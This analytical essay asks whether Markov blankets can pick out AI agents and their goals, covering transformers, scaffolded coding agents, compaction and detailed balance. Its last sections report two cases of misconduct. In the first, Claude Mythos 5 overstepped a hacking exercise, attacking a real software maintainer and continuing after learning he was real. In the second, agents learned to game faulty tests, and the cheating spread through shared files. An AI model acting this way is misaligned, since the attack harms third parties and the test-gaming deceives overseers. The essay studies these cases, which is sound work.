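The user of Beck and Ramstead's algorithm makes that choice and several others. According to the documentation of *pyDMBD*, the algorithm's code, the user decides what counts as an element and what to measure about it. The user also sets the number of objects, the length of each summary, and the number of "roles", the different ways in which elements with the same label can behave. (The fuse needed several roles because its burned and unburned parts both belong to the environment.) These numbers are mainly upper limits, since the fitting can use fewer, as it did when it left six of the eleven objects in the artificial cell unused. The algorithm doesn't require anyone to label the agent beforehand, which improves on drawing the boundary by hand.

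When the data are weak, the user's expectations can decide the result. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* extends the algorithm by penalising partitions that fail to meet stated requirements, such as what a cup must do. If the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine the type of object. That may suit a designer, but an auditor who specified what an agent's boundary should look like could find such a boundary even when the data contained no evidence for it.

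None of the published demonstrations involves an AI system. The code also includes scripts for Friston's 2013 particle soup and a flock of birds, which are simulations too. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) comes closer to deployed AI with a proposal for digital twins, software models that accompany robots and other physical AI agents on a network. Each twin would regularly measure the conditional mutual information between its internal states and possible boundary variables, and adjust its blanket without a separate detection algorithm. But this measurement requires knowing which states are internal, and an auditor looking for an unknown agent would not have that information.

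### Programs that move or multiply

Unlike a flame, which spreads to the next point on the fuse, a program can move to a computer on another continent. Suppose the observed elements are memory cells on two machines, and a program moves from one machine to the other. Its old cells must change from interior to environment, and its new cells from environment to interior. The labelling rule allows this only if each cell counts as boundary for at least one recorded moment in between. This could fairly describe a slow transfer, since cells that are sending or receiving data do act as an interface. But if the transfer takes ten seconds and the recording has one entry a minute, the cells switch directly between interior and environment in the recording, which the rule forbids. The algorithm would have to treat the program as one object that vanished and another that appeared.

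Even with frequent recordings, the new cells may look nothing like the old ones. If the second machine compresses or encrypts its memory, the same internal state produces different measurements. The user would have to allow an extra role for the new cells and have enough data to show that both sets of cells follow the same z.

Copying also makes agents hard to count. Two copies that receive the same inputs and make no random choices stay in the same state, so a search based on statistics would count them as one agent, as it did with Zarncke's identical controllers. Once their inputs differ, their states diverge, and eventually two summaries describe them better than one.

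The copies also share a past. If the original program chose a random password before it was copied, both copies now have that password, and messages sent since then don't explain the match. To make the copies independent, a blanket has to include the entire program, because that is what passed between the machines during copying.

Critch considers identical programs in connection with functional decision theory, in which an agent treats every system that runs its function as itself. On this view, all copies of a program could be one agent. Critch points out that this moves the boundary problem from physical space into a space of possible algorithms, where someone still has to define an algorithm's inputs, outputs and internal states.

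In practice, an engineer would follow a program by a process number, a cryptographic key or a fingerprint of its files. For software that a company has registered, this is much easier than searching for blankets, and it works across machines. But such an identifier is the single variable that represents the agent in Eisenstat's argument, and an engineer who knows it has already found the program. If a program had copied itself without anyone's knowledge and changed its files, the auditor would have to search the raw data. Zarncke expects this search to be hard for systems like language models, because they run across several computers and may depend on human operators.

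## A language model answering a prompt

A language model that only answers prompts is easier to examine than a program that moves or copies itself. Its training has finished, so its weights (the numbers it learned) no longer change. It has no tools and no memory of earlier conversations. Its engineers know every variable and every link between variables, so they can work out its Markov blankets from the design instead of estimating them from noisy recordings.

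### From a prompt to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains the process using OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits "Elephants don't play" into five tokens: "Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play". It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and adds a signal for the token's position. These lists then pass through 96 blocks, one after another. In each block, a step called attention combines information from different positions, and a small neural network transforms the result. After the last block, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

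The surrounding software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. GPT-3's was 2,048, and those of current models are much larger.

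### A blanket at every layer

Write x(t) for the token at position t, and h(l, t) for the activations there after block l, meaning the numbers that the model has computed by that stage. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, attention in these models runs only from left to right, so the activations at one position depend only on the text up to that position. The network of dependencies has three kinds of arrow:

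- from the token x(t) to the starting numbers h(0, t);
- from h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) to h(l, t);
- from the final activations and a random draw u(t) to the next token x(t+1), when the model is writing.

When the user is writing, the next token comes from the user instead of the model. Every arrow leads to a later block or a later token, so the network has no loops. The rule about parents, children and co-parents therefore applies exactly, and the dispute about whether it works in systems with feedback doesn't apply here.

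The text of the conversation is one Markov blanket. Suppose a user who types "Elephants don't play" is equally likely to be writing an essay on AI or a children's story. The model gives "chess" a probability of 0.8 and "football" 0.2 in either case, because it receives nothing from the user except the text.

The blanket has to include both sides of the conversation. Suppose the essayist is happy only with "chess" and the children's author only with "football", and the log contains only the user's messages. If the user's next message is "Thanks", the probability that the user is writing an essay rises to 0.8. Learning that the model wrote "chess" then raises it to 1. The model's activity therefore carries information about the user's purpose that the user's messages alone don't provide.

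The activations after any block form another blanket. Anyone who knows the activations after block 40 at every position can compute everything in blocks 41 to 96 without seeing the prompt. Knowing only what block 40 added would not be enough, because each block adds its result to its input, and that result would leave out any information that bypassed the block.

As the model writes, its output tokens also carry information from the last block back to the first. The top 56 blocks therefore fit the four-way partition of active inference, with the activations after block 40 as sensory states and the written tokens as active states. The top 55 or 57 blocks fit it equally well.

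### Independence that comes free

Most of these independencies are trivial. Apart from the random draw, the computation is deterministic, so once we know the text, each activation has only one possible value. A quantity with one possible value is independent of everything. In the equation for conditional independence,

p(h, e | x) = p(h | x) p(e | x)

p(h | x) is 1 for the value that the model computes and 0 for every other value, so the equation holds for any external variable e.

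The text is thus a blanket separating the outside world from any set of activations, even an arbitrary one such as a single number in block 7 or every third number in block 50. The 12,288 numbers at one position after one block have about 10³⁶⁹⁹ subsets, and the text is a blanket for all of them. An auditor who tested these subsets for conditional independence would find it every time, but would learn only that the program is deterministic.

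This assumes that we know the weights. For an auditor who can use the model only through a website, the weights are another unknown, and they connect the model to the world through its training text. They also connect separate conversations. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, seeing the mistake in one conversation helps an observer predict it in another, even though no message has passed between the two. A blanket around a single conversation therefore has to include the weights, just as a blanket between two copies of a program has to include what the copies inherited.

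Information also survives in the other direction. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last position. The distance between the two sets of activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that random initial weights have zero probability of landing in it. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. It also shows that ordinary training almost surely never moves the weights into that set.

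They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations at all positions by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the activations there. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the model's output probabilities. The full list of 50,257 probabilities would then also identify the prompt, but the one token the software draws from it carries at most 15.6 bits of information.

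The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. If GPT-3 stored each activation in 16 bits, the activations at the last position could take enough different values to distinguish all prompts of up to about 12,500 tokens. With a longer context window, some prompts would have to share the same activations at that position. The activations at all positions together avoid this limit, because each position has to identify only one more token.

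Friston and colleagues conjectured that each history of a particle's senses has its own most likely internal history, which can stand for the particle's beliefs. Nikolaou and colleagues have in effect proved this for idealised transformers. But their proof also covers an untrained network with random weights, which produces gibberish. That network has the same blankets as a trained model and meets the same condition for having beliefs, as does a file that stores the prompt.

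A more informative test is whether the activations hold beliefs in a form that the network uses. Ehrlich and colleagues could check this in the small transformers they had trained on pairs of interacting agents, because they could calculate the correct Bayesian beliefs about each agent. Training produced activations from which a linear formula could read these beliefs almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992 after 50,000 steps). They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, which shows that the beliefs affect its output, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

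However, these are beliefs about whoever produced the text. Ehrlich and colleagues also cite Zhu and co-authors, who decoded the beliefs of a story's protagonist from a language model's activity. An auditor who found something like a goal in the activations would still have to show that it guides the model's own choices, because it might belong to a character in the story or to the user.

### A token that is an action and then a sensation

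When the model writes "chess" at step 6, that token is an output, and at step 7 it is part of the text that the model reads. In active inference terms, the token is an active state at step 6 and a sensory state at step 7. The time stamps remove the contradiction of one variable being both, as they do for the cooler in the control box.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares this to a person who can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences, as in the psychiatric condition called delusion of control. Chat software marks whose turn it is, but the markers are also tokens. Someone running a model on their own computer can type "football" into the model's turn, and the activations that follow will be the same as if the software had drawn that word. The model can still use its activations from the previous position, which include its prediction, so it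 might detect an inserted word that it had given a very low probability. But it couldn't distinguish a plausible insertion from a word drawn at random from its own prediction.

A language model answering a prompt resembles a strange particle, a noise-free system whose actions affect its internal states only through its sensory states. The definition assumes continuous motion, and a language model moves in steps, but if we ignore that difference, a model at temperature zero seems to qualify. When the software writes "chess", this affects the model's internal states only when the model reads the word in the text.

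The same program, running in the same way, can be a strange particle or an ordinary one, depending on whether we treat the growing text as external or as part of the particle. If the text is external, the token the model writes returns to it through its sensory states, so the model is strange. If the text is part of the particle, the written token is an active state that directly affects the next activations, so the model is ordinary.

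At temperatures above zero, the model draws each token at random, and a noisy particle can't be strange. A modeller could get round this by treating each random number as an external input, much as Friston and colleagues do with sensory noise. The model would then be strange again, but only because the modeller had counted the random number generator as part of the outside world, even though it may run on the same computer.

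Training does not affect whether a language model counts as a strange particle. At temperature zero, an idealised network with random weights is also deterministic, reads its own output only as text and has distinct activations for every prompt. According to Friston and colleagues, strange particles look as if they have agency. By this standard, a network that writes gibberish looks as much like an agent as one that can write a working program, and a user could disqualify either by raising the temperature. The definition describes how a system's outputs return to it, so it is of very little use for judging whether the system is pursuing anything.

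### Passive models and slow loops

Researchers who apply active inference to language models disagree more about action than about blankets. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues described the models that generative AI systems learn as "passive". An organism's model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of the organism's actions. The organism can therefore test its model by intervening in the world, which they consider essential to genuine understanding. *Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that an organism usually acts before each sensation, for instance by moving its eyes, and that it has to keep itself alive while it learns.

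*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes language models from organisms by where their predictions come from. A language model's predictions follow from the preceding text and the statistics of language. An organism's predictions must also agree with the sensations typical for it, and the organism acts to make those predictions come true.

Writing a reply differs from this sort of action, although it can look similar because the model predicts "chess" and then "chess" appears. The software draws each word from the prediction and doesn't favour words that would make the rest of the reply more predictable. Suppose one word has probability 0.6 and leads to text with an expected surprisal of 3, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to text with an expected surprisal of 1. Including the surprisal of the word itself, the totals are 3.5 and 1.9.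 An agent that acted to minimise surprisal over the whole reply would always choose the less probable word. Ordinary sampling chooses it four times in ten, and a model at temperature zero never does. Reinforcement learning can reward whole replies, so it could build a preference for certain outcomes into the probabilities. That preference would come from the reward, and an auditor could not infer it from the fact that the model makes predictions.

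Kulveit and colleagues argue that passivity is a matter of degree. They treat a model's outputs as active states and its training texts as sensory states. The outputs can change those texts because people publish what the model writes, carry out plans it suggests, connect it to other software and pick up ideas from it. On this account, language models fit active inference except that the loop from action back to perception is slow or incomplete. They wrote that training a new generation "happens only once a year or so" and that the effects of earlier outputs mostly didn't reach it.

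They use a thought experiment to explain why this loop matters. A woman sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and wants to know which person on the screens is her. Knowing her own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would work much better. They predict that models will likewise become more self-aware by observing more of the effects of their outputs.

Part of this disagreement is about where to draw the boundary. Kulveit and colleagues mainly consider a succession of models, which lasts for years and has training data as its sensory input. A single model answering a prompt has the conversation as its sensory input, and its loop through the user can take seconds. They acknowledge a minimal version of this faster loop. The same product can therefore be part of a slow loop or a fast one, depending on the boundary, and the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't specify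 which boundary to use.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, and they start from the same kind of self-production that other researchers use to distinguish cells from thermostats. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself.
- **Normativity:** its goals come from what it needs in order to continue.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings.

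A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions for agency. It makes its own membrane, sugar is good for it because its metabolism needs sugar, and it does the swimming itself. A language model depends on people to build and run it, its training objective comes from outside, and it does nothing until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that it partly meets the last condition, because each word it generates changes its next input. They also find it hard to say what the agent would be, since it could be the text being processed, the blocks that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. They prefer to describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

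*The Problem of Meaning* offers a possible reply on normativity, proposing that minimising expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own norm. It also considers the objection that such an agent would only be a model of autonomy, as a simulation of intelligence may lack intelligence. Even if this objection fails, the proposal doesn't cover ordinary language models, because their developers don't train them to minimise expected free energy.

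### Premises that deployment has overtaken

Some of these arguments relied on facts about language models that had changed by 2026, such as the yearly training cycle. Leading developers now release new versions every few months, though a new version isn't necessarily trained from scratch. Faster releases shorten the loop that Kulveit and colleagues described only if the effects of one model's outputs reach the training of the next.

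Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that language models still scored far behind humans on tests of agents, and that it was too early to judge whether they could work even "as if" they were agents. With tools, models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People can therefore no longer dismiss the question of whether models have goals by saying that models can't carry out a plan.

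Another premise was that a model never "realizes" its mistakes unless someone prompts it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often correct an earlier step unprompted. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that developers trained the model to do this, so the standard of correctness still isn't the model's own. That reply is consistent with their definition, but an auditor predicting whether the model will persist with a task needs to know that it corrects itself, wherever the standard came from.

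Their claim that a model has no internal state needs qualifying, because the software saves time by storing some of the results it computed for earlier tokens. Anyone with the text and the weights can recompute these results, so they add no memory beyond the text. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest asking a model to think of a number and keep it secret. A model that writes only visible text has nowhere to store one. If we then ask many times, each time from the same saved conversation, whether the number is above five, the model may answer yes on some runs and no on others, because no stored number determines the answer.

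Many reasoning models, however, write their intermediate steps in text that the user doesn't see. If the hidden text contains a 7 and the software keeps it for the next question, a competent model should answer yes on every run. The visible conversation no longer determines the activations, because several hidden texts are compatible with it. The conversation is still a Markov blanket around the hidden text, which can affect the user only through the visible reply. But the independence of the hidden text and the user, given the conversation, is no longer trivial, and an auditor who sees only the conversation could miss a plan in the hidden text.

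The contrast with passive learning has weakened, because in reinforcement learning a model's own outputs determine how its weights change next. It has not disappeared, because developers still begin by training the model on text it didn't choose. Deployment has not affected the argument from self-production, because people still build, run and repair language models.

### Verdicts on the two readings

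On the instrumental reading, it doesn't matter that a language model has so many blankets, because different blankets are useful for different purposes. An engineer studying block 41 can work from the activations after block 40 and ignore the prompt. An auditor studying a reply can save the text, change one word and run the model again, knowing that nothing else differs.

The auditor can look for a goal by replacing a correct figure with a wrong one while the model is halfway through a calculation. If the model goes back and repairs this and many other kinds of error, the hypothesis that it is trying to get the right answer predicts its behaviour well. The auditor should still compare this with the simpler hypothesis that the model is continuing the text in a typical way. A network with random weights would fail the comparison, since no goal would help to predict its gibberish. The text is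 a better boundary for this purpose than the top 56 blocks because the auditor can state the goal in terms of the text.

On this reading, a test could meet all four demands for a particular model and task. It could exclude systems whose behaviour a goal doesn't help predict, choose a boundary by how well it supports predictions, identify a goal, and work without anyone labelling the agent in advance. The auditor would use the blanket to decide what to hold fixed and where to intervene, but would judge whether the system is a goal-directed agent by whether a goal helps predict its behaviour.

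The realist reading handles this case much worse because it gives no obvious reason to prefer one of these blankets. Engineers can locate every activation in the computer's memory, so all of the blankets correspond to something physical. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats the boundary as a statistical measure of the scale of a system's "Self", which for GPT-3 would give a nested series of selves, one for each block. A realist would need a further premise to choose the text interface over the others.

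The blankets don't supply a goal either. If a system prefers whatever it usually does, then after each prompt the model prefers whichever text it is likely to write. This restates the model's probabilities, and we can't use it to predict whether the model would correct the auditor's wrong figure. The realist can easily meet only one demand, that the test work without labels, because anyone can read the dependencies from the design. But an untrained network has the same dependencies, so they can't be used to exclude it.

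## A language model with tools, memory and a control loop

Most AI systems that companies sell as agents are language models run by a control program. This program, or scaffold, gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly until it finishes a task. For a model that only answers prompts, the text of the conversation is a natural boundary. A scaffolded agent also reads and changes files, runs commands and sometimes starts other agents, so it has several natural boundaries that enclose different things.

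### One session of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a login page that rejects correct passwords. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, use the same basic loop:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and the record of the session so far.
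2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open the file that checks passwords.
3. The scaffold decides whether to allow the request and, if so, runs the tool.
4. It adds the result to the record, where the model will read it on the next call.
5. Some of these requests write to memory. The model might save a note for later sessions, such as "start the database before running the tests".
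6. When the record has almost filled the context window, the scaffold replaces most of it with a summary. Engineers call this compaction.
7. The scaffold goes back to the first step.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle as the core of every AI agent. The cycle needs very little code; the complete loop of a research prototype, printed in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), is 18 lines long.

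Compaction matters most for drawing a boundary, because it changes what the agent remembers. Among the agents that *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares, only Cline lets the model decide when to compact. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that Claude Code compacts when fewer than about 13,000 tokens of context remain. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the scaffold then reloads its standing instructions, the project's main instruction file and the saved notes from disk, and rereads up to five recently changed files. The summary replaces rules that apply only to certain folders, and the scaffold reloads them only when the model next opens a matching file, so until then such a rule can be on disk but missing from the context.

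### A memory file in three places

Claude Code has two kinds of memory file. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model writes one kind, a developer writes the other, and the scaffold feeds both back to the model. Suppose instead that a user and an agent both edit a single file that contains the line "ask before deleting anything".

This file doesn't yet fit into the four groups of states that active inference uses. If the user is external and the model is internal, and both change the file directly, it belongs to none of the groups, because the rule about what may influence what allows no state that both sides change directly. We have to add some of the commands and messages that pass between them, and there are at least three ways to do this:

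- The file is inside the agent, as an internal state. The user's save command is then a sensory state, and the text that the user's editor displays is an active one.
- The file is on the blanket, as a sensory state. The user changes it directly, and the model changes it through a write command, which is an active state.
- The file is outside, as an external state. The model's write command is again active, and the text that the scaffold loads from the file is sensory.

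All three descriptions obey the rule and apply to the same software. If the user deletes the line overnight, while the agent isn't running, then in the first description the agent has lost one of its own rules. In the second its senses have changed, and in the third the world has changed and the agent hasn't detected the change yet. But all three predict that the model will start work the next morning without that line in its context. Whether the line was part of the agent's goal or an instruction in its surroundings depends on where we put the file in our description.

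Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, repeat the criticism that blankets suit open systems badly, because the boundaries of such systems are often porous or short-lived. That isn't the trouble here. The scaffold can log every edit, so each of the three boundaries can be exact. (An auditor who has only the finished file is worse off, because of the co-parent problem.)

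### Four candidates for the agent

There are at least four units that somebody might reasonably call the agent. With a complete log, each has a blanket over its history.

| Unit | What the log must contain | Where the task is |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The text and the reply in every call | Outside, in the text |
| The model with its memory | Messages and edits by the user, tool results, summaries, tool requests | Inside |
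| The whole loop | Messages and edits by the user, and traffic with other systems | Inside |
| A team of agents | The team's traffic with people and other systems | Inside, possibly divided among members |

The model is the easiest to define, but it can't store the task. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to use outside traces to rebuild whatever persists. One copy of a model may be repairing a login page while another copy tries to break into one as a security test for a different customer. The two tasks can't belong to the model, though a tendency that shows up in both sessions could.

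Counting the memory as part of the agent brings the task inside, but then we have to decide whether the agent or a separate program does the summarising. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes an agent whose scaffold was set to compact its context after a single message. When Waites asked whether it had experienced compaction, the agent said it had not. It could describe the summary in its context accurately, but it explained the summary as a briefing that the system had provided. Waites calls this explanation completely wrong. It is wrong if the agent is the whole loop, which had just summarised its own record. If the agent is only the model and its context, the explanation is roughly correct, because a separate program produced the summary and handed it over. When Waites added a line to the prompt giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly.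 Asking a system is therefore an unreliable way for an auditor to find its boundary, since one line of text can reverse the answer.

Whether we treat the second unit or the third as the agent affects how we describe a blocked action. *Harness Engineering* reports that Codex can pass a requested command to a second language model for approval. Suppose the first model asks to delete a customer database and the second refuses. If the agent is the whole loop, it considered deleting the database and decided against it. If the agent is the first model with its memory, it tried to delete the database and the second model stopped it. The first description is enough for a company that wants to know whether its data are safe, but a company that plans to replace the reviewer with a cheaper one needs the second.

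Teams of agents add another layer of blankets. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports that in Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the model can write a script that starts up to 1,000 subagents, with at most 16 running at once. Each subagent is a scaffolded agent with its own context, and the script passes results between them. The log of one user's request may therefore contain a thousand blankets inside a larger one.

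### Measuring what persists from a log

Perrier and Bennett propose a way to check whether the things that are supposed to define an agent are present when it acts. They describe a scaffold's state at each step by the text in the context window, the contents of the memory store, a set of on–off policy settings, and the documents the software has retrieved for that step. The investigator lists the ingredients of the agent's identity, such as its role, its task and the rules it must follow, and turns each into a condition that a program can check. An ingredient is active at a step if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output.

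The investigator then divides the log into windows of several steps and calculates two scores:

- Weak persistence is the share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step, though not necessarily the same one.
- Strong persistence is the share of windows in which all the ingredients are active at a single step.

Suppose the ingredients are the task of repairing the login page and a rule against touching customer records, and the log has ten windows. Both ingredients appear somewhere in nine of the windows, but only three windows include a step at which both are in the context together. Weak persistence is then 0.9 and strong persistence is 0.3. An agent like this could recite its task or its rule when asked about either, and still choose most of its actions with one of them missing. Perrier and Bennett prove that the gap can be as large as possible with a construction in which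 one ingredient is active at every even step and the other at every odd step, so weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0.

Strong persistence can still mislead, because everything may be present together at one step while the agent does something important at another. An auditor worried about one risky command should shrink the window to the step at which the model issued it. The two scores are then the same, and both show only whether the rule was present at that step.

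The scores also depend on where the investigator looks for an ingredient. In one of Perrier and Bennett's examples, a privacy rule in the memory store doesn't count as active until the software retrieves it. But their formal definition lets the investigator specify an ingredient as an entry in the memory store, and then it counts as active whenever the entry exists. The same rule can therefore score 0 or 1 before it is retrieved. This choice is similar to deciding where to put the memory file, except that the investigator has to state it in advance.

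These scores can be calculated without finding a Markov blanket, and they don't reveal one. The investigator chooses the scaffold and the list of ingredients, so the method can't discover an agent that nobody suspected. A thermostat whose target never changes would score 1 on both measures. The scores could help to choose among the four units, since a task that disappears at every compaction belongs to the conversation and not to anything longer-lived. Perrier and Bennett leave measurements on real systems to future work.

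### Detailed balance

Perrier and Bennett start from a stated goal and look for it in the log. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead try to recover what a system tends towards from its movements alone. Their result is relevant to the steady state that the free energy principle usually assumes.

Detailed balance is a stricter condition than a steady state. Write P(g | f) for the probability that a system in state f moves next to state g, and π(f) for the share of time it spends in f. Detailed balance holds if, for every pair of states,

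π(f) P(g | f) = π(g) P(f | g)

So moves from f to g are as common as moves from g to f. For example, if a system spends three quarters of its time in A and a quarter in B, and moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.3, then 7.5% of its steps go from A to B and 7.5% go from B to A. A system that always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A is also steady, spending a third of its time in each state, but it circulates in only one direction, and this kind of circulation breaks Markov blankets defined at a single instant.

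If detailed balance holds, every state has a height, or potential V, and

ln [P(g | f) / P(f | g)] = V(f) − V(g)

(Song and colleagues include a scaling factor, which we can absorb into V.) In the two-state example, the potential of B is higher than that of A by ln 3, or about 1.1. A state's potential is then its steady-state surprisal, up to a constant. If we infer a system's preferences from what it usually does, V describes those preferences.

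Song and colleagues first tested this with a word game. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on, such as WIZARDS. They asked for another such word and used the answers as new starting words. GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made 20,000 attempts. Claude produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 13, whereas GPT-5 Nano produced 645, enough for a proper test. Any three words form a triangle, and detailed balance requires the probabilities of the three steps around it to have the same product in both directions. In 140 triangles, the two products agreed to within the sampling error.

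The second test used a program that searches for formulas to fit a set of measurements, with several language models proposing new formulas from old ones. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas and chose the heights V that best fitted all the transitions. For pairs of formulas with moves in both directions, the correlation between the two sides of the equation above was 0.92.

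Because they fitted the heights to the same data, the fitting itself could produce some correlation. To check this, they sent each formula's transitions to random destinations and repeated the analysis, and the correlation was about 0. Simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly gave 0.97. In the word game, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.77, between limits of 0.15 and 0.90. The correlation fell to 0.37 for an agent whose states were strings of random integers, which were meaningless to the model. So the tendency, though approximate, seems real, at least for these tasks.

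### What this means for the steady-state assumption

The word game has something close to a single steady state, because GPT-5 Nano could get from almost any of its words to almost any other (630 of the 645). By contrast, once a coding agent has repaired the login page, it has no reason to break the page again, and its record and notes keep growing until the session ends. A state that the system never revisits takes up no share of its time in the long run. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by treating a single formula as the whole state and having the program choose starting formulas almost uniformly. They therefore measured how the models move from a given formula, more than where a working system would settle.

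The control loop also runs in only one direction. The scaffold sends a prompt, the model requests a test, the scaffold runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt. If we take these stages as the states, detailed balance fails completely, whether or not it holds between successive formulas. Song and colleagues themselves warn that the description may not suit agents whose states involve a lot of tool use and contact with the outside world, which is most of what a coding agent does.

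Even exact detailed balance wouldn't guarantee a blanket. A scaffolded agent's potential would also have to split up as a rock's energy does, with no term joining inside and outside, and nobody has shown that it does. Song and colleagues did not test for blankets or divide their states into an inside and an outside.

The potential also doesn't reliably reveal the goal. The task in the word game was to produce a new word whose letters add up to 100. Claude's lowest-potential state was ATTITUDE, and it went straight there from most other words. Starting from ATTITUDE, it failed to find a different valid word in 3,480 of 3,542 attempts. If we assumed that a system prefers what it usually does, we would conclude that Claude preferred to get stuck at ATTITUDE. In the formula search, the models tended towards formulas of low potential, which did not necessarily fit the measurements better. The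 potential describes the models' habits, and an auditor would still need to find out what goal, if any, those habits serve.

### Boundaries that engineers build

Engineers who can't find a boundary in an existing system can build a new system that has them. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes nested agents, each behind its own Markov blanket. Each agent states its expectations and preferences in ordinary language. Preferences pass from the outer agents to the inner ones, with human values in the outermost layer. Wen divides each agent's memory into four parts: the language model, the current prompt, a store of past experiences, and a collection of tools and prompt templates. In this scheme, replacing the language model creates a new generation of agent.

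This design could make an auditor's work much easier, because if an inner agent can receive preferences only through one channel, and in English, the auditor can read them. The design also resolves the question about the memory file, because it assigns a place to every kind of memory. It is still a proposal, with experiments planned on a set of visual puzzles.

Somebody would have to check that the blankets hold, because agents in Wen's design can share knowledge through their tools and templates. A change that one agent makes to a shared template could reach another agent without passing down the hierarchy. Critch's measure of infiltration would be suitable for finding such leaks.

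If the auditor finds no leak, that shows only that the software works as its designer intended. The engineer decided where the module ends and wrote the code that blocks other traffic, and could have done the same for a spelling checker. The module's independence from everything else, given its messages, is therefore not evidence that it is an agent. A stated preference doesn't show what the module pursues either, because a language model can receive an instruction in plain English and do something else.

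### An incident with a complete record

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

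Investigators knew where the boundary was because they had the transcript, including the model's commands, the results that came back and the reasoning it wrote along the way. But they didn't know what goal the model had been pursuing. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated. It may have been trying to finish the exercise within the rules and been mistaken about the facts, or it may have accepted whatever conclusion let it keep going.

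These explanations make different predictions about what happens when the facts become clear. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compacted the transcript just before the attack and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then let the model continue, while another program made up the results of its commands. After 16 such additions, the model still attacked in every run. When the investigators instead stopped and asked it about an attack, with the same summary in its context, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

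This makes an honest mistake much less likely. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was probably biased towards completing its task, but they describe the motive as "difficult to analyse". They also say its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They lacked the information about its training needed to settle this, and their evidence comes only from hacking exercises.

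The summary carried the session's past into the next call, so the investigators could edit it to change what the model knew while leaving the rest alone. The boundary helped them find where to intervene, but only the interventions gave them evidence about the goal. The three runs also show a limit of persistence scores. A log would have recorded the instruction not to attack as active, because it was still in the context when the model went ahead with the attack.

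### One agent or the group

Some behaviour seems to belong to a group of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the answer the faulty test expected. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with fixed weights.

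When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared file listing its teammates' code submissions and whether each was accepted or rejected. In that setting, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

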